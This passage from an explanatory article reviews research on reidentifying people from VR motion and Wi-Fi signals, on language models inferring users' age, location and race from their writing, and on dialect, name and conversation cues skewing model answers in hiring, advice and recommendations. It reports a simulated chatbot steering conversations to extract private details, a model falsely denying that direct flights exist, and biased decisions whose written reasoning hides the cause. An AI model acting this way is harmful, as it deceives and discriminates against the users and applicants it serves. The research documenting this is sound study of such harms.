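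An attacker who knows about the masking can also adapt to it, for example by masking their own training recordings the same way and learning the differences that remain. Ibragimov and colleagues report that attackers who know the method consistently do better than those who don't. Yet of the 50 papers on defences in their survey, 26 tested only uninformed attackers, 11 tested only informed ones, and five tested both. Many published results may therefore overstate the protection. Results from different papers are also hard to compare, because hiding among thousands of people is easier than hiding among a few, and the number of people in the tests ranged from 4 to 56,082, with a median of 61.

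Most of the defences also cover only part of the problem. Forty-two of the 50 papers aimed to prevent recognition, but only six tried to protect demographic attributes. A player who can't be identified may still reveal their age or a disability. If a program masks eye movements but not head movements, an attacker can use the head movements instead.

The drawbacks of masking depend on where it is applied. On a leaderboard, the operator can verify the score from the original recording and then publish a masked copy, so masking does not affect play. The published copy may still misrepresent the player, because smoothing makes fast movements look slow and noise makes steady hands look shaky. Ibragimov and Ragan showed 286 people recordings that one of these simple methods had altered by between 1 and 11 cm, and asked whether they would be willing to share them. The size of the alteration affected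 their answers, but their ratings of the distortion, the remaining risk and their trust in the method explained those answers far better. This is partly expected, since the same people gave the ratings and the answers in one sitting. Still, a developer cannot judge a mask by the size of the alteration alone.

In a live game, other players need to see each movement as it happens, so masking has to work almost instantly. *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023) proposes a system for this. Live masking can affect how the game feels to play, and in a competition it could give a player an unfair advantage, such as a longer reach. Of the 30 papers in the survey on defences that operate during use, only ten included a study with users. Software masking also doesn't protect people from the headset's maker, which has the original data. To prevent the maker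 from identifying them, people would have to change how they move, for instance by wearing shoes that alter their gait, or interfere with the sensors. Only three papers examined such methods.

People who walk past a router have even fewer ways to avoid being identified. Todt and colleagues found that discarding many of the reports barely reduced identification accuracy, so making devices send them less often would not help much. Adding noise to the signals could slow the connection or cause data loss. Encrypting the reports would keep out eavesdroppers without the network's password, but would require changing the Wi-Fi standard and could leave existing devices incompatible.

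## Personal attributes that language models infer from text

People reveal things about themselves in what they write. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and it predicts better if it takes account of who is writing.

Suppose half the writers in the training text spell a word "colour" and half spell it "color". If nothing earlier in a document indicates which spelling the writer uses, a model does best by giving each a probability of 50%. But if the writer has already mentioned "my flat", and 90% of people who write that also write "colour", a model can use this cue to raise the probability of "colour" to 90%. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. With logarithms to base 2, using the cue cuts the average penalty for this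 word from 1 to 0.47.

The model could learn this as a link between two words, but "flat" also makes "lorry", "queue" and prices in pounds more likely, and so do hundreds of other cues. An internal estimate of the writer's country can replace all those separate links, which is probably why training tends to produce one. Nobody has to label any documents as British for this to happen. The same reasoning applies to age, sex and occupation, which also affect people's choice of words.

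### What a short message gives away

The writer of this invented message states no age, home or job:

> Just off my third night in a row and handover ran late again, so I missed the tram. The bairns are at their gran's. Remember taping the Top 40 off the radio?

People say "bairns" for children in Scotland and parts of northern England. Edinburgh is the only Scottish city with trams, and most of the northern English cities that have them lie outside the area where people say "bairns". Edinburgh is therefore the best guess, although neither clue would be enough alone. Nurses, police officers and factory workers, among others, work night shifts, but the word "handover" makes a nurse more likely. People taped songs off the radio mostly before 2000, so the writer is probably at least in their late thirties. Having children who still need looking after makes the writer less likely to be over 55.

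Any of these guesses could be wrong. The writer might, for example, be a hospital porter who has just moved to Manchester. But the cues are ordinary words, so software that deletes names, addresses and dates would leave the message almost unchanged.

### The Reddit test

Guessing a writer's personal attributes from their text is called author profiling. Earlier work, summarised in *SPARC* (2026), trained classifiers for particular attributes, usually age and gender. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large test of whether general-purpose language models could do this without such training.

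"Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy via Inference with Large Language Models" tested whether nine models could infer Reddit users' age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, relationship status and income from their comments. The sample contained 5,814 comments by 520 users, taken from forums likely to contain personal details. GPT-4 did best, getting 85.5% of the answers right with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. Its first guess was right 97.8% of the time for sex, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income. In one illustration, a commuter complains of getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 answers Melbourne, where drivers often have to make this manoeuvre.

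Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours reading the Reddit profiles and recording what they could infer and how sure they were. They could see the names of the forums, which the models could not, and could search the web for the harder cases. They did not ask the users whether the answers were correct, so the 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. If a reader and GPT-4 both assumed that a nurse was a woman, the test would count that as correct even if the nurse was a man.

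The test also leaves out most of the 4,160 possible labels (eight attributes for each of 520 people), because the researchers were sure enough of only 1,066. The results don't measure how often GPT-4 would be right about an attribute that a human reader could not infer.

The researchers estimate that the models needed a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time that people did to infer personal attributes. A stalker could always read one person's old comments closely, but a company or government could now have a model read everyone's.

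Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that steers a friendly conversation towards clues about the user's location, age and sex. It guessed 59.2% of these correctly. The users were other copies of GPT-4, told not to reveal the information, so the result only suggests what would happen with people.

### Newer models

To protect the Reddit users, Staab and colleagues did not publish the profiles, so other teams can't simply repeat the test on newer models. Many instead use SynthPAI, a public collection of about 7,800 comments that language models wrote while playing invented people. Some recent studies also use older models. *GraphProfiler* (2026) compares three ways of profiling users, on SynthPAI and on real Reddit histories, but runs them all on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

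*Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) examined what GPT-5.2 could infer about people from their chatbot conversations. Its answers earned high scores 67% of the time for current residence, but only 45% of the time for family composition.

Language models can sometimes identify who wrote an anonymous text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also gave the correct username for 31% of recent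 Reddit comments, and for 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. When it reported a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time.

A model needs to have seen an author's other writing to name them, but not to infer their attributes. In a set of 91 stories, Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older model, named none of the writers it had rated as unknown to it. But a model could infer from the message about the tram that its writer was in Edinburgh, even if she had never published anything.

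### Guesses that nobody requested

In all these tests, the researchers asked the model to guess. A chatbot might also guess when a user only wants advice, and Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this in *DAIQ*. They collected 212 questions with no explicit clue to who was asking, such as what to know before going on a cruise. For each question, they asked 18 models to give the asker's gender, race, income and education, and whether the asker lived in a city or the country. Since the questions contain no real evidence of these attributes, the researchers counted every answer other than a refusal to guess as a failure.

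GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time for all five attributes, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most models guessed men more often than women. GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, attributed 157 questions to men and 53 to women. Nearly all of most models' guesses were "White" for race and "urban" for place. Some models were cautious only about the most sensitive attributes. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, seldom guessed race or gender but guessed education for more than 95% of the questions.

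These high rates show that many models will guess without evidence when instructed to, but not that they guess without being asked while answering a question about cruises. The prompt instructed the models to choose the best option for each attribute, listed only two options, and did not mention "unknown". When Panda and colleagues allowed "Unknown" and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, most of the guesses disappeared.

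Panda and colleagues tried to close this gap for three of the 18 models by comparing each one's ordinary answer with answers it wrote for a man and for a woman. They report that the ordinary answer was closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. For questions GPT-4.1 Mini attributed to men, the average distance was 0.93 to the man's version and 0.96 to the woman's. But on the usual scale, a distance of 0.93 would mean that two answers to the same question had almost nothing in common. The figures look more like similarities, and if they are, the ordinary answers to these questions were closer to the woman's version.

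### Reading the model's picture of its user

Looking inside the model is more direct. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot model.

The researchers had no real conversations labelled with users' details, so they had language models write 13,900, each with an imaginary user who had a specified attribute, such as age. To infer age, for example, they added the words "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and ran the probe on the model's internal activations at that point. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute, on conversations not used to train them.

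They then changed the encoded attribute to see whether the answers changed. They used a second set of probes, trained on the model's state at the end of the user's message, without the added words. While the model wrote its answer, they shifted its internal numbers in the direction that one of these probes linked to, say, high or low status. GPT-4 then had to tell which of two answers came from which shift. It succeeded for 93% to 100% of the 30 questions per attribute, where guessing would give 50%. In one case the model had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a shift towards low status it said there were no direct flights. Strong shifts clearly change the model's answers, but the experiment doesn't show how much the model's unaltered estimate of an attribute affects an ordinary answer.

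Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that displayed the four readings beside the chat and let users correct them. Nineteen people tried it. After six messages, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. However, all the participants had degrees, and the categories were broad, with "adult" covering everyone from 18 to 64. A dashboard that always displayed "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right about 86% of the time, assuming nobody was over 64. Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the model's inferences about them, though most still wanted the dashboard.

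The probes' accuracy on the invented conversations has also turned out to be weak evidence. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on counts of words and short strings of letters in the same conversations, without using a language model.

| Attribute | Chen and colleagues' probe | Garg's text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
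| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

The imaginary users were told to reveal their attributes, so those attributes could be inferred from their wording. Garg points out that the probe scores therefore neither prove nor disprove that the model forms a picture of its user. A similar doubt applies to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), which estimated the ages of SynthPAI's 300 invented authors from the internal state of a Qwen model. The average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median age, but that comparison doesn't show how accurate estimates from the wording alone would have been. This matters less for privacy, because someone who obtained the internal state without the text could still use it to estimate age.

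In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) designed a better-controlled test. They trained their probes only on opening lines in which users either stated their group or gave no personal information, so the probes could not learn stereotypes from the training data. The researchers then applied the probes to conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits that people associate with particular groups.

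The topics changed the readings considerably. In Google's Gemma 2, the probe classified the user as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian topics. In Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The exact figure for Gemma is doubtful because its readings also became more erratic as neutral conversations went on. Even when users stated their gender, the probe on Llama gave the wrong one up to 38.6% of the time if they then discussed topics associated with another gender.

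Asking the chatbot directly would not have revealed any of this. When the simulated user asked questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers.

Neplenbroek and colleagues, like Chen's team, took their readings after an added sentence such as "I think the race of this user is", which in effect requests a guess that the model might not otherwise form. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by reading the model's state at the end of an ordinary request for five films. They compared pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user had dropped hints about race, gender or age. When the hints suggested that the user was Black, larger internal differences correlated with larger changes in the recommended films in all five models (correlations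 of 0.49 to 0.82). Hints that the user was White did not change the films in any of the models. Removing the internal difference could suppress the change in recommendations.

This is the best evidence of the three that models respond to such hints without being asked, but it doesn't prove that they infer race. One of the hints is a mention of Kwanzaa, an African American holiday, and a model could recommend different films because of the topic, without estimating who the user is.

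### Whether people can protect themselves

Someone who wants to keep an attribute private could remove the clues before sharing a text. Staab and colleagues tried this with a commercial tool that deletes places, names, organisations, dates, ages and sums of money. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool worked best when the user had more or less stated the attribute. In the cases that human readers found hardest, the tool lowered accuracy by less than eight percentage points.

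People might prevent these inferences better than a tool, because they know what they want to hide. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested this with 240 American adults and short texts from SynthPAI. Each text allowed a language model to infer one of eight attributes. Participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each attribute. They then learned which one it could infer and rewrote the text to prevent the inference.

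Participants spotted the attribute at risk 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best with location, at 67%, and worst with occupation, at 21%. They also often suspected attributes that were not at risk. They averaged 0.58 on a score that gave equal weight to spotting the real risk and ruling out the others. Answering "likely" every time would have scored 0.5.

Only 28% of the participants' rewrites hid the attribute, even though the participants knew by then which one to hide. ChatGPT succeeded with 50% of the texts when given the same information. Rescriber, a tool that detects personal details and suggests replacements, found something to change in 78% of the texts. It protected 24% of those when it replaced the details with placeholders and 12% when it used vaguer terms.

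Rewrites that successfully hid a personal attribute removed the clue itself. In a text that read "MBA felt right; doors opened career-wise & personally!", changing "MBA" to "Getting my degree" hid the writer's education, but deleting "career-wise" while keeping "MBA" did not. Another text described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Munich Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace", but a model could still work out the location. One participant hid the location by writing "local ghost story spot", changing the monarch to a man and dropping the word "ornate".

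Wang and colleagues analysed 124 of the rewrites in detail. Participants paraphrased in 60% of them, but this strategy worked least often, in 37% of cases. Deleting the clue worked in 63%, replacing it with something more general in 67%, and making the text ambiguous in 71%, though only 14 rewrites used ambiguity. These rates are useful only for comparing strategies, because the researchers deliberately chose similar numbers of successful and failed rewrites.

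Better automatic rewriting may make personal attributes harder to infer. *Stop Tracking Me!* (2026) presents a defence that reduced the accuracy of open models on real Reddit text to below 5%, although only part of it works against closed models such as GPT-4o. Desai and colleagues found that AI rewriting only partly hides who wrote a text, because clues in the content survive. Deleting old posts doesn't help against models that have already trained on them.

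## How inferred attributes change a language model's answers

A language model that can work out a user's race or age might still give that user the same answer as everyone else. To test this, researchers write two versions of a request that differ only in an implicit cue, such as a name or a dialect, and compare the model's answers. Linguists developed this matched design decades ago to study attitudes to speech, playing listeners recordings in two languages or dialects and asking them to judge the speakers.

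Suppose a researcher has a model screen 100 CVs, each once under a name common among Black Americans and once under a name common among White Americans. The model accepts both versions of 40 CVs and neither version of 48. It accepts nine CVs only under the Black name and three only under the White name, so the acceptance rates are 49% and 43%. Qualifications can't explain the six-point gap, because the two sets of CVs are otherwise identical. The name seems to have changed 12 decisions, but the gap is only six points because three changes in one direction cancelled three in the other. If the model's answers vary from run to run, however, some of the 12 would have changed anyway. A careful researcher therefore also checks how much the answers change when she alters a detail that shouldn't matter.

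A matched test can show that the cue changed the answer, but not that the model inferred an attribute from it. The model may be responding to the cue itself, as with the mention of Kwanzaa, so a researcher has to intervene inside the model to show that it uses the attribute.

### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, applied the matched design to African American English. They used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into standard American English. One pair starts "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers inserted each text into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and recorded the probability that a model gave to various adjectives as the next word. For an adjective $x$, the measure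 of bias is the average over the texts of

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{dialect version})}{p(x\mid\text{standard version})}.$$

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after the dialect version and 0.2% after the standard one, the ratio is 1.5 and its logarithm is positive, so the model associates laziness more with the dialect. A second set of tweets, which were not translations of each other and so differed in topic as well as dialect, gave similar results, so the two sets are reported together.

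The study covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans instead, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Psychologists have recorded Americans' racial stereotypes several times since 1933, and the models' associations with the dialect were most similar to the 1933 stereotypes, but even less favourable.

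The dialect affected the models' hypothetical decisions as well as their choice of adjectives. The models linked it to less prestigious jobs, such as cook and guard, and linked standard English to jobs such as professor and economist. The strength of a job's association with the dialect explained about 19% of the variation in prestige. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases with the dialect and 62.1% with standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with the dialect and 22.8% with standard English. These rates do not predict real verdicts, because no court would try someone on the evidence of a tweet alone.

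Larger models were better at processing African American English but more biased against it. Training on human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to adjust the model, improved the models' output only when race was explicit. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which did. For the dialect, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. One possible reason is that the scoring models used in this kind of training also tend to give lower scores to texts in the dialect, according to research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026).

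The unfavourable associations probably attach to the wording itself, where training that targets explicit mentions of race does not reach them. If a model simply inferred that the writer was Black and then applied its general view of Black people, the dialect should have produced the favourable adjectives. Hofmann and colleagues also found that single features of the dialect, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to trigger the stereotypes.

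### Dialect bias in newer models

More recent models still show the bias, but its size depends on the test. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models with 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English, and measured how strongly each model linked the writer to adjectives that might matter to a landlord, neighbour or roommate. Negative adjectives were on average about 17% more likely after African American English than after the standard version. The difference was small compared with its variation from case to case (an effect size of 0.18). If the differences followed a bell curve, the African American English version would score higher for negative adjectives in about 57% of comparisons, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

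Abdullah and Orji also found that dialect changed the scores only modestly more than a trivial detail did, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Dialect also made some opposite descriptions more likely at once, such as "dirty" and "clean" for a roommate, which no coherent stereotype would do. Part of the measured difference may therefore be a general effect of unfamiliar text.

Results for two Nigerian varieties support the idea that models react to wording more than to an inferred group. Models associated Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, but formal Nigerian English with fewer, although both varieties suggest a Nigerian writer. The evidence is limited because a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

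Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness, on a scale from 1 to 5. The tweets came in 2,019 pairs, each with a dialect version and a standard English version. When the models rated each tweet separately, all three favoured standard English, mostly by small to moderate amounts. When they saw both versions together, the gaps generally grew, and DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52% on average. Other versions of Llama showed bias in the same direction, but seeing both versions together did not consistently increase it.

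A slight preference for standard English may never change a decision when a program checks each applicant against a low pass mark, but it can decide every case when the program has to choose between two equally good applicants.

Kondapally's team found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse in side-by-side comparisons, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues found. The two findings are compatible because Hofmann's team named a group of people, whereas Kondapally's named the variety of English and asked for ratings of the text. A rater who is told that one text is in standard English might well call it more "articulate" without judging the writer, so low ratings for articulateness are weaker evidence of prejudice than low ratings for intelligence.

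The two studies show that the bias persisted beyond the models Hofmann and colleagues tested. Neither included the leading models of late 2026, so they don't show how strong the bias is in those models.

### Names and colleges in hiring

Hiring tests that signal race by name can show the opposite bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whom to interview from real CVs, changing only the candidate's name to suggest a race and gender. With a short, simple prompt that warned against discrimination, the models treated the groups almost equally, as earlier studies had found.

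The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 to 11 points for the open model Mistral Small. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points, and they always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

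The gap stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, so those phrases don't seem to explain the gap's direction. The anti-discrimination instructions might also have contributed, but the main results can't show whether they did, because every prompt contained one of four such instructions.

Asking the models to reason in writing before deciding removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%. An employer who tested only the first prompt would have found no bias and had no warning that adding one sentence could bring it back.

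The written reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in any of the justifications. Karvonen and Marks looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, in a test where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. They examined 63 CVs for which changing the demographic signal had reversed the decision, and found only neutral-sounding grounds in the reasoning, with no reference to race or gender. A reviewer could detect the bias only by comparing the decisions on both versions of a CV.

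Removing names does not solve the problem, because other details can suggest race. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the CVs and added one line saying the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The open models again favoured the candidates affiliated with the historically Black colleges. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so this comparison alone does not show that the models were responding to race.

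Better evidence comes from editing the numbers that make up a model's internal state. Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of artificial examples to find the direction along which this state differed, on average, between Black and White people. They then set every candidate's value along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, leaving the rest of the internal state unchanged. If Black candidates average 5 and White candidates 1, for instance, everyone gets 3.

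In the four open models tested, the edit brought the racial gap below 2.5 points and usually below 1. It also greatly reduced the gap from college affiliation, although the direction was found without using colleges. This suggests that the models treated the college as a sign of race and used race in the decision. On a standard test of general knowledge, two of the models lost less than half a point, but the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

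The dialect and hiring studies may have found opposite biases because a distinctively Black name or college comes close to stating a candidate's race, while dialect also evokes the low regard many people have for it. Hofmann's team had already found that models respond favourably when race is explicit. The studies used different models and tasks, so nobody has tested this explanation directly. But a developer who checks only names could conclude that a model favours Black applicants and miss that it marks down those who write in dialect.

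### Advice after a real conversation

Dialects and names are convenient for experiments, but most users reveal their attributes through a mixture of topics, opinions and style. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. They ended each one with a fixed question in the user's voice, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom, and recorded how Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered. The questions could be answered with yes, no or a salary, and the right answer did not depend on the attributes under study. A doctor checked this for the medical questions.

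| Subject | Differences in the answers |
|---|---|
| Medicine | Both models tended to advise non-White users to seek care more often than White users, except those of mixed ethnicity. Older users received this advice less often, as did non-binary users from Qwen3. |
| Law | Llama3 gave women and non-binary users more answers in their favour than men. Qwen3 did so for Black users compared with White users, but gave fewer to users of mixed ethnicity. |
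| Politically charged facts | Both models gave more liberal answers to women, non-binary and Hispanic users, and more conservative ones to Black and older users. |
| Government benefits | Both models told women and non-binary users less often than men that they were eligible. |
| Salary | Both models suggested less for non-White and older users. Llama3 suggested more for women than for men, and Qwen3 more for non-binary users. |

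For some groups and subjects, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly. This means that the probability of "yes" shifted by more than chance would easily explain, not necessarily that the answer changed from "yes" to "no". The average differences by gender and ethnicity were mostly within about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which would move a probability of 50% to at most 52.5%. The largest salary difference was just over $400. For the medical and legal subjects, the researchers selected the questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect.

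The study is more realistic than a matched test but provides weaker evidence about causes, because the conversations differed in much more than one cue. Some users may have stated their identity. The conversations came from an existing collection in which many participants had been asked to discuss their values or a controversial subject. A model might therefore give a more conservative answer because the user had just expressed conservative opinions.

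Ethnicity is also hard to separate from geography. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, and the estimates for ethnicity did not adjust for region. A model that advised a Black user differently could have been responding to a conversation about Lagos or Nairobi. The results are therefore good evidence that earlier conversation changes answers that ought to stay fixed, and that it affects some groups more than others, but weak evidence that the models inferred ethnicity and acted on it.

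### Following a cue through the model

Yan and colleagues, whose study of film recommendations appeared in the previous section, controlled the conversations more tightly and traced the effect of the hints inside the models. They had GPT-4o write 50 scenarios, each with several versions. In every version, the user made five remarks on the same sequence of topics, then ended with the same request for five films. In some versions, each remark contained one hint about a particular group, drawn from nine groups covering race, gender and age. In others, the remarks were neutral filler.

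One measure of the change in the films was the distance in meaning between the plot summaries of the two lists. The other was the share of films in the hinted list that GPT-4o classed as associated with the hinted group, minus the same share for the neutral list. A human who repeated some of the labelling agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the films for race but only 63% for age. The hints changed the films significantly on at least one measure in 31 of 45 combinations of model and group. Hints that the user was Black or a child had an effect in all five models.

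To find where in the model this happened, Yan and colleagues reran the neutral conversation but replaced the internal state at one layer with the state from the hinted conversation. They swapped only the state at the last position before the answer. Then they measured how close the probabilities for the first word of the answer came to those in the hinted conversation. If the two conversations originally differed by 0.20 and the swap reduced the difference to 0.05, that layer accounted for about three quarters of the effect. They repeated this for every layer and kept the ten with the highest scores for each group.

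In those layers, they measured how far the hints had moved the internal state:

$$s=\frac{\lVert A_{\text{hints}}-A_{\text{neutral}}\rVert}{\lVert A_{\text{request}}\rVert}.$$

Here $A$ is the model's internal state, the bars denote the length of a vector, and $A_{\text{request}}$ is the state when the model sees only the request for films. Larger values of $s$ generally went with larger changes in the recommendations. The highest correlation, 0.87, was for hints in Llama-3-8B that the user was Asian. For adults and adolescents, the correlation between $s$ and changes in plot was close to zero in most models.

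A positive correlation is not very surprising, since a model computes its answer from these internal states. The correlation is mainly useful for showing where to intervene. For each type of attribute, Yan and colleagues averaged the differences between hinted and neutral conversations to get a single direction, then reduced the model's internal state along that direction. They did this in three of the models, using conversations that combined two kinds of hint, such as race and age.

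On the plot-based measure, this method matched or beat an instruction to ignore demographics in 16 of 18 tests. On Qwen3-8B, its effect was up to 9.2 times as large, though the absolute changes were small (0.055 versus 0.006).

The strength of the intervention matters more. At strength 1, it deletes the component along the direction exactly. At strength 5, which produced the ratio of 9.2, it reverses the component and quadruples its size, so 2 becomes −8. Only 39% to 59% of the films stayed the same at strength 5, compared with 76% to 89% at strength 1. Pushing the state equally far in a random direction also changed the plots, so some of the measured success came from general disruption.

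The results are more modest when measured with the labels. In Qwen3-8B conversations with hints about race and age, exact deletion lowered the share of films associated with race by 5.9 percentage points, and the instruction lowered it by 4.9. With hints about race and gender, the instruction lowered it by 4.4 points and exact deletion by 1.9. In Llama-3-8B, the instruction beat the intervention in four of six tests, even when the researchers chose the best strength for the intervention. But the instruction is also unreliable, and in some tests it increased the share of films associated with the hinted attribute. Removing the internal signal often works better than the instruction, but a developer would have to test both on their own model.

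Yan and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of one attribute without changing the effect of another. In Mistral-7B, removing the gender direction lowered the share of gender-associated films by 16.9 points and left the share of race-associated films almost unchanged. But the targeted share fell significantly in only seven of the 18 tests, and the other attribute's share stayed the same in only three of those seven. The separation failed most clearly in Qwen3-8B. Removing the race direction lowered the share of race-associated films by 13.0 points, but also lowered the share of age-associated films by 10.4 points. Removing the gender direction lowered the share of age-associated films by 12.8 points and the share of gender-associated films by only 3.0. The directions for different attributes evidently overlap in this model, so a developer who tried to suppress a gender stereotype could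 also stop the model from adapting to a child.

### When answers barely change

Some tests show little or no effect. Kearney and colleagues cite a study in which advice on where to live and which university to attend did not differ significantly between African American English and standard English. The simple hiring prompts showed almost no bias, and hints that a user was White had no significant effect on the film recommendations.

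In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested how GPT-4o in ChatGPT responds to users' politics, with mixed results. They stored four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters in ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions, which carry over into new chats. The opinions covered guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, and never mentioned a party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects and compared the answers with those from a neutral account with no stored opinions.

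ChatGPT's choice of news stories showed no relation to the user's politics. It named mostly the same scientific developments and gave very similar answers about the effects of climate change. Its answers differed more clearly on open questions about what should be done. When asked how to improve America, it suggested securing the border to the user whose custom instructions included Republican opinions, and automatic voter registration and clean energy to the user whose instructions included Democratic ones.

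Those suggestions fit the users' opinions, but the study is too small to show how consistent the pattern is. Most questions had only one answer per condition, and ChatGPT's answers vary even for the same user. The researchers also compared pairs of answers by the share of their distinct words that appeared in both. The average was 23% for the two Republican versions, one using memory and the other custom instructions, and 24% or 25% for a Republican version and a Democratic one. By this crude measure, two answers for Republicans were no more alike than an answer for a Republican and one for a Democrat. The two Democratic versions were somewhat more alike, at 30%.

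### Adapting an answer or changing it

Some differences between answers are appropriate. A child who asks for films should get different suggestions from an adult, and Yan and colleagues warn that suppressing the age signal could remove a useful protection. A reader who seems new to a subject may need simpler words, and someone who writes "flat" and "lorry" will probably prefer prices in pounds. Asking people to state all this first would be tedious, and a poor guess does little harm if they can see and correct it.

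None of these reasons applies when the correct answer is the same for everyone. If two people ask whether the same symptom needs a doctor, and nothing about them affects the medical answer, telling one "yes" and the other "no" means at least one got bad advice. The model can explain its advice differently to each person, but the advice should be the same. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu similarly propose that chatbots should not personalise answers when users are looking for information.

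Sometimes the correct answer depends on the attribute. Suppose a benefit is available from the age of 65, and a model can infer from a user's writing, with 80% accuracy, whether they have reached that age. If it answers based on that guess, it will misinform one user in five. It could give everyone a correct answer with little extra effort by saying that the benefit starts at 65 or asking the user's age, so guessing is hardly worth the risk.

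Recommendations are harder to judge, because many different lists of films or policies can be reasonable. But users may not know what the model has left out. A person who asks how to improve America and gets border security as a suggestion can't tell that someone else got voter registration. It would help if the answer included the assumption behind it, or suggestions that didn't depend on that assumption. An answer can also go beyond leaving things out and give false information. In the experiment on flights to Hawaii described earlier, shifting the model's estimate of the user towards low status led it to answer that there were no direct flights. It could have adapted to the user by listing a cheaper connecting flight first, without denying that a direct flight existed.

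Adapting answers to inferred attributes is hardest to justify when a model makes decisions about someone other than the user. A job applicant gains no convenience from a model's guess about her race, and she usually can't see the guess or correct it. Even a small difference in the model's answer can decide who gets an interview, and the model's written reasons may not mention the guess. An employer can check for this by submitting the same application with different cues about race, using the full prompt it will use in practice.

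## Removing the attribute from the inputs or from the model

A developer who finds that a model uses race or sex can try to remove the attribute from the input data or from the model's internal representation. Removing it from the data works only if the remaining inputs can't be used to predict it.

### A hiring tool that learned gender from words

Dastin (2018) reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that Amazon ran into this problem when it tried to automate the screening of job applicants. From 2014, a team built programs that read CVs and gave each candidate one to five stars. It trained 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. Most of the CVs Amazon had received over the previous ten years came from men. By 2015, the company had realised that the system was not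 rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. Although CVs don't usually state the applicant's sex, the system marked down those that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

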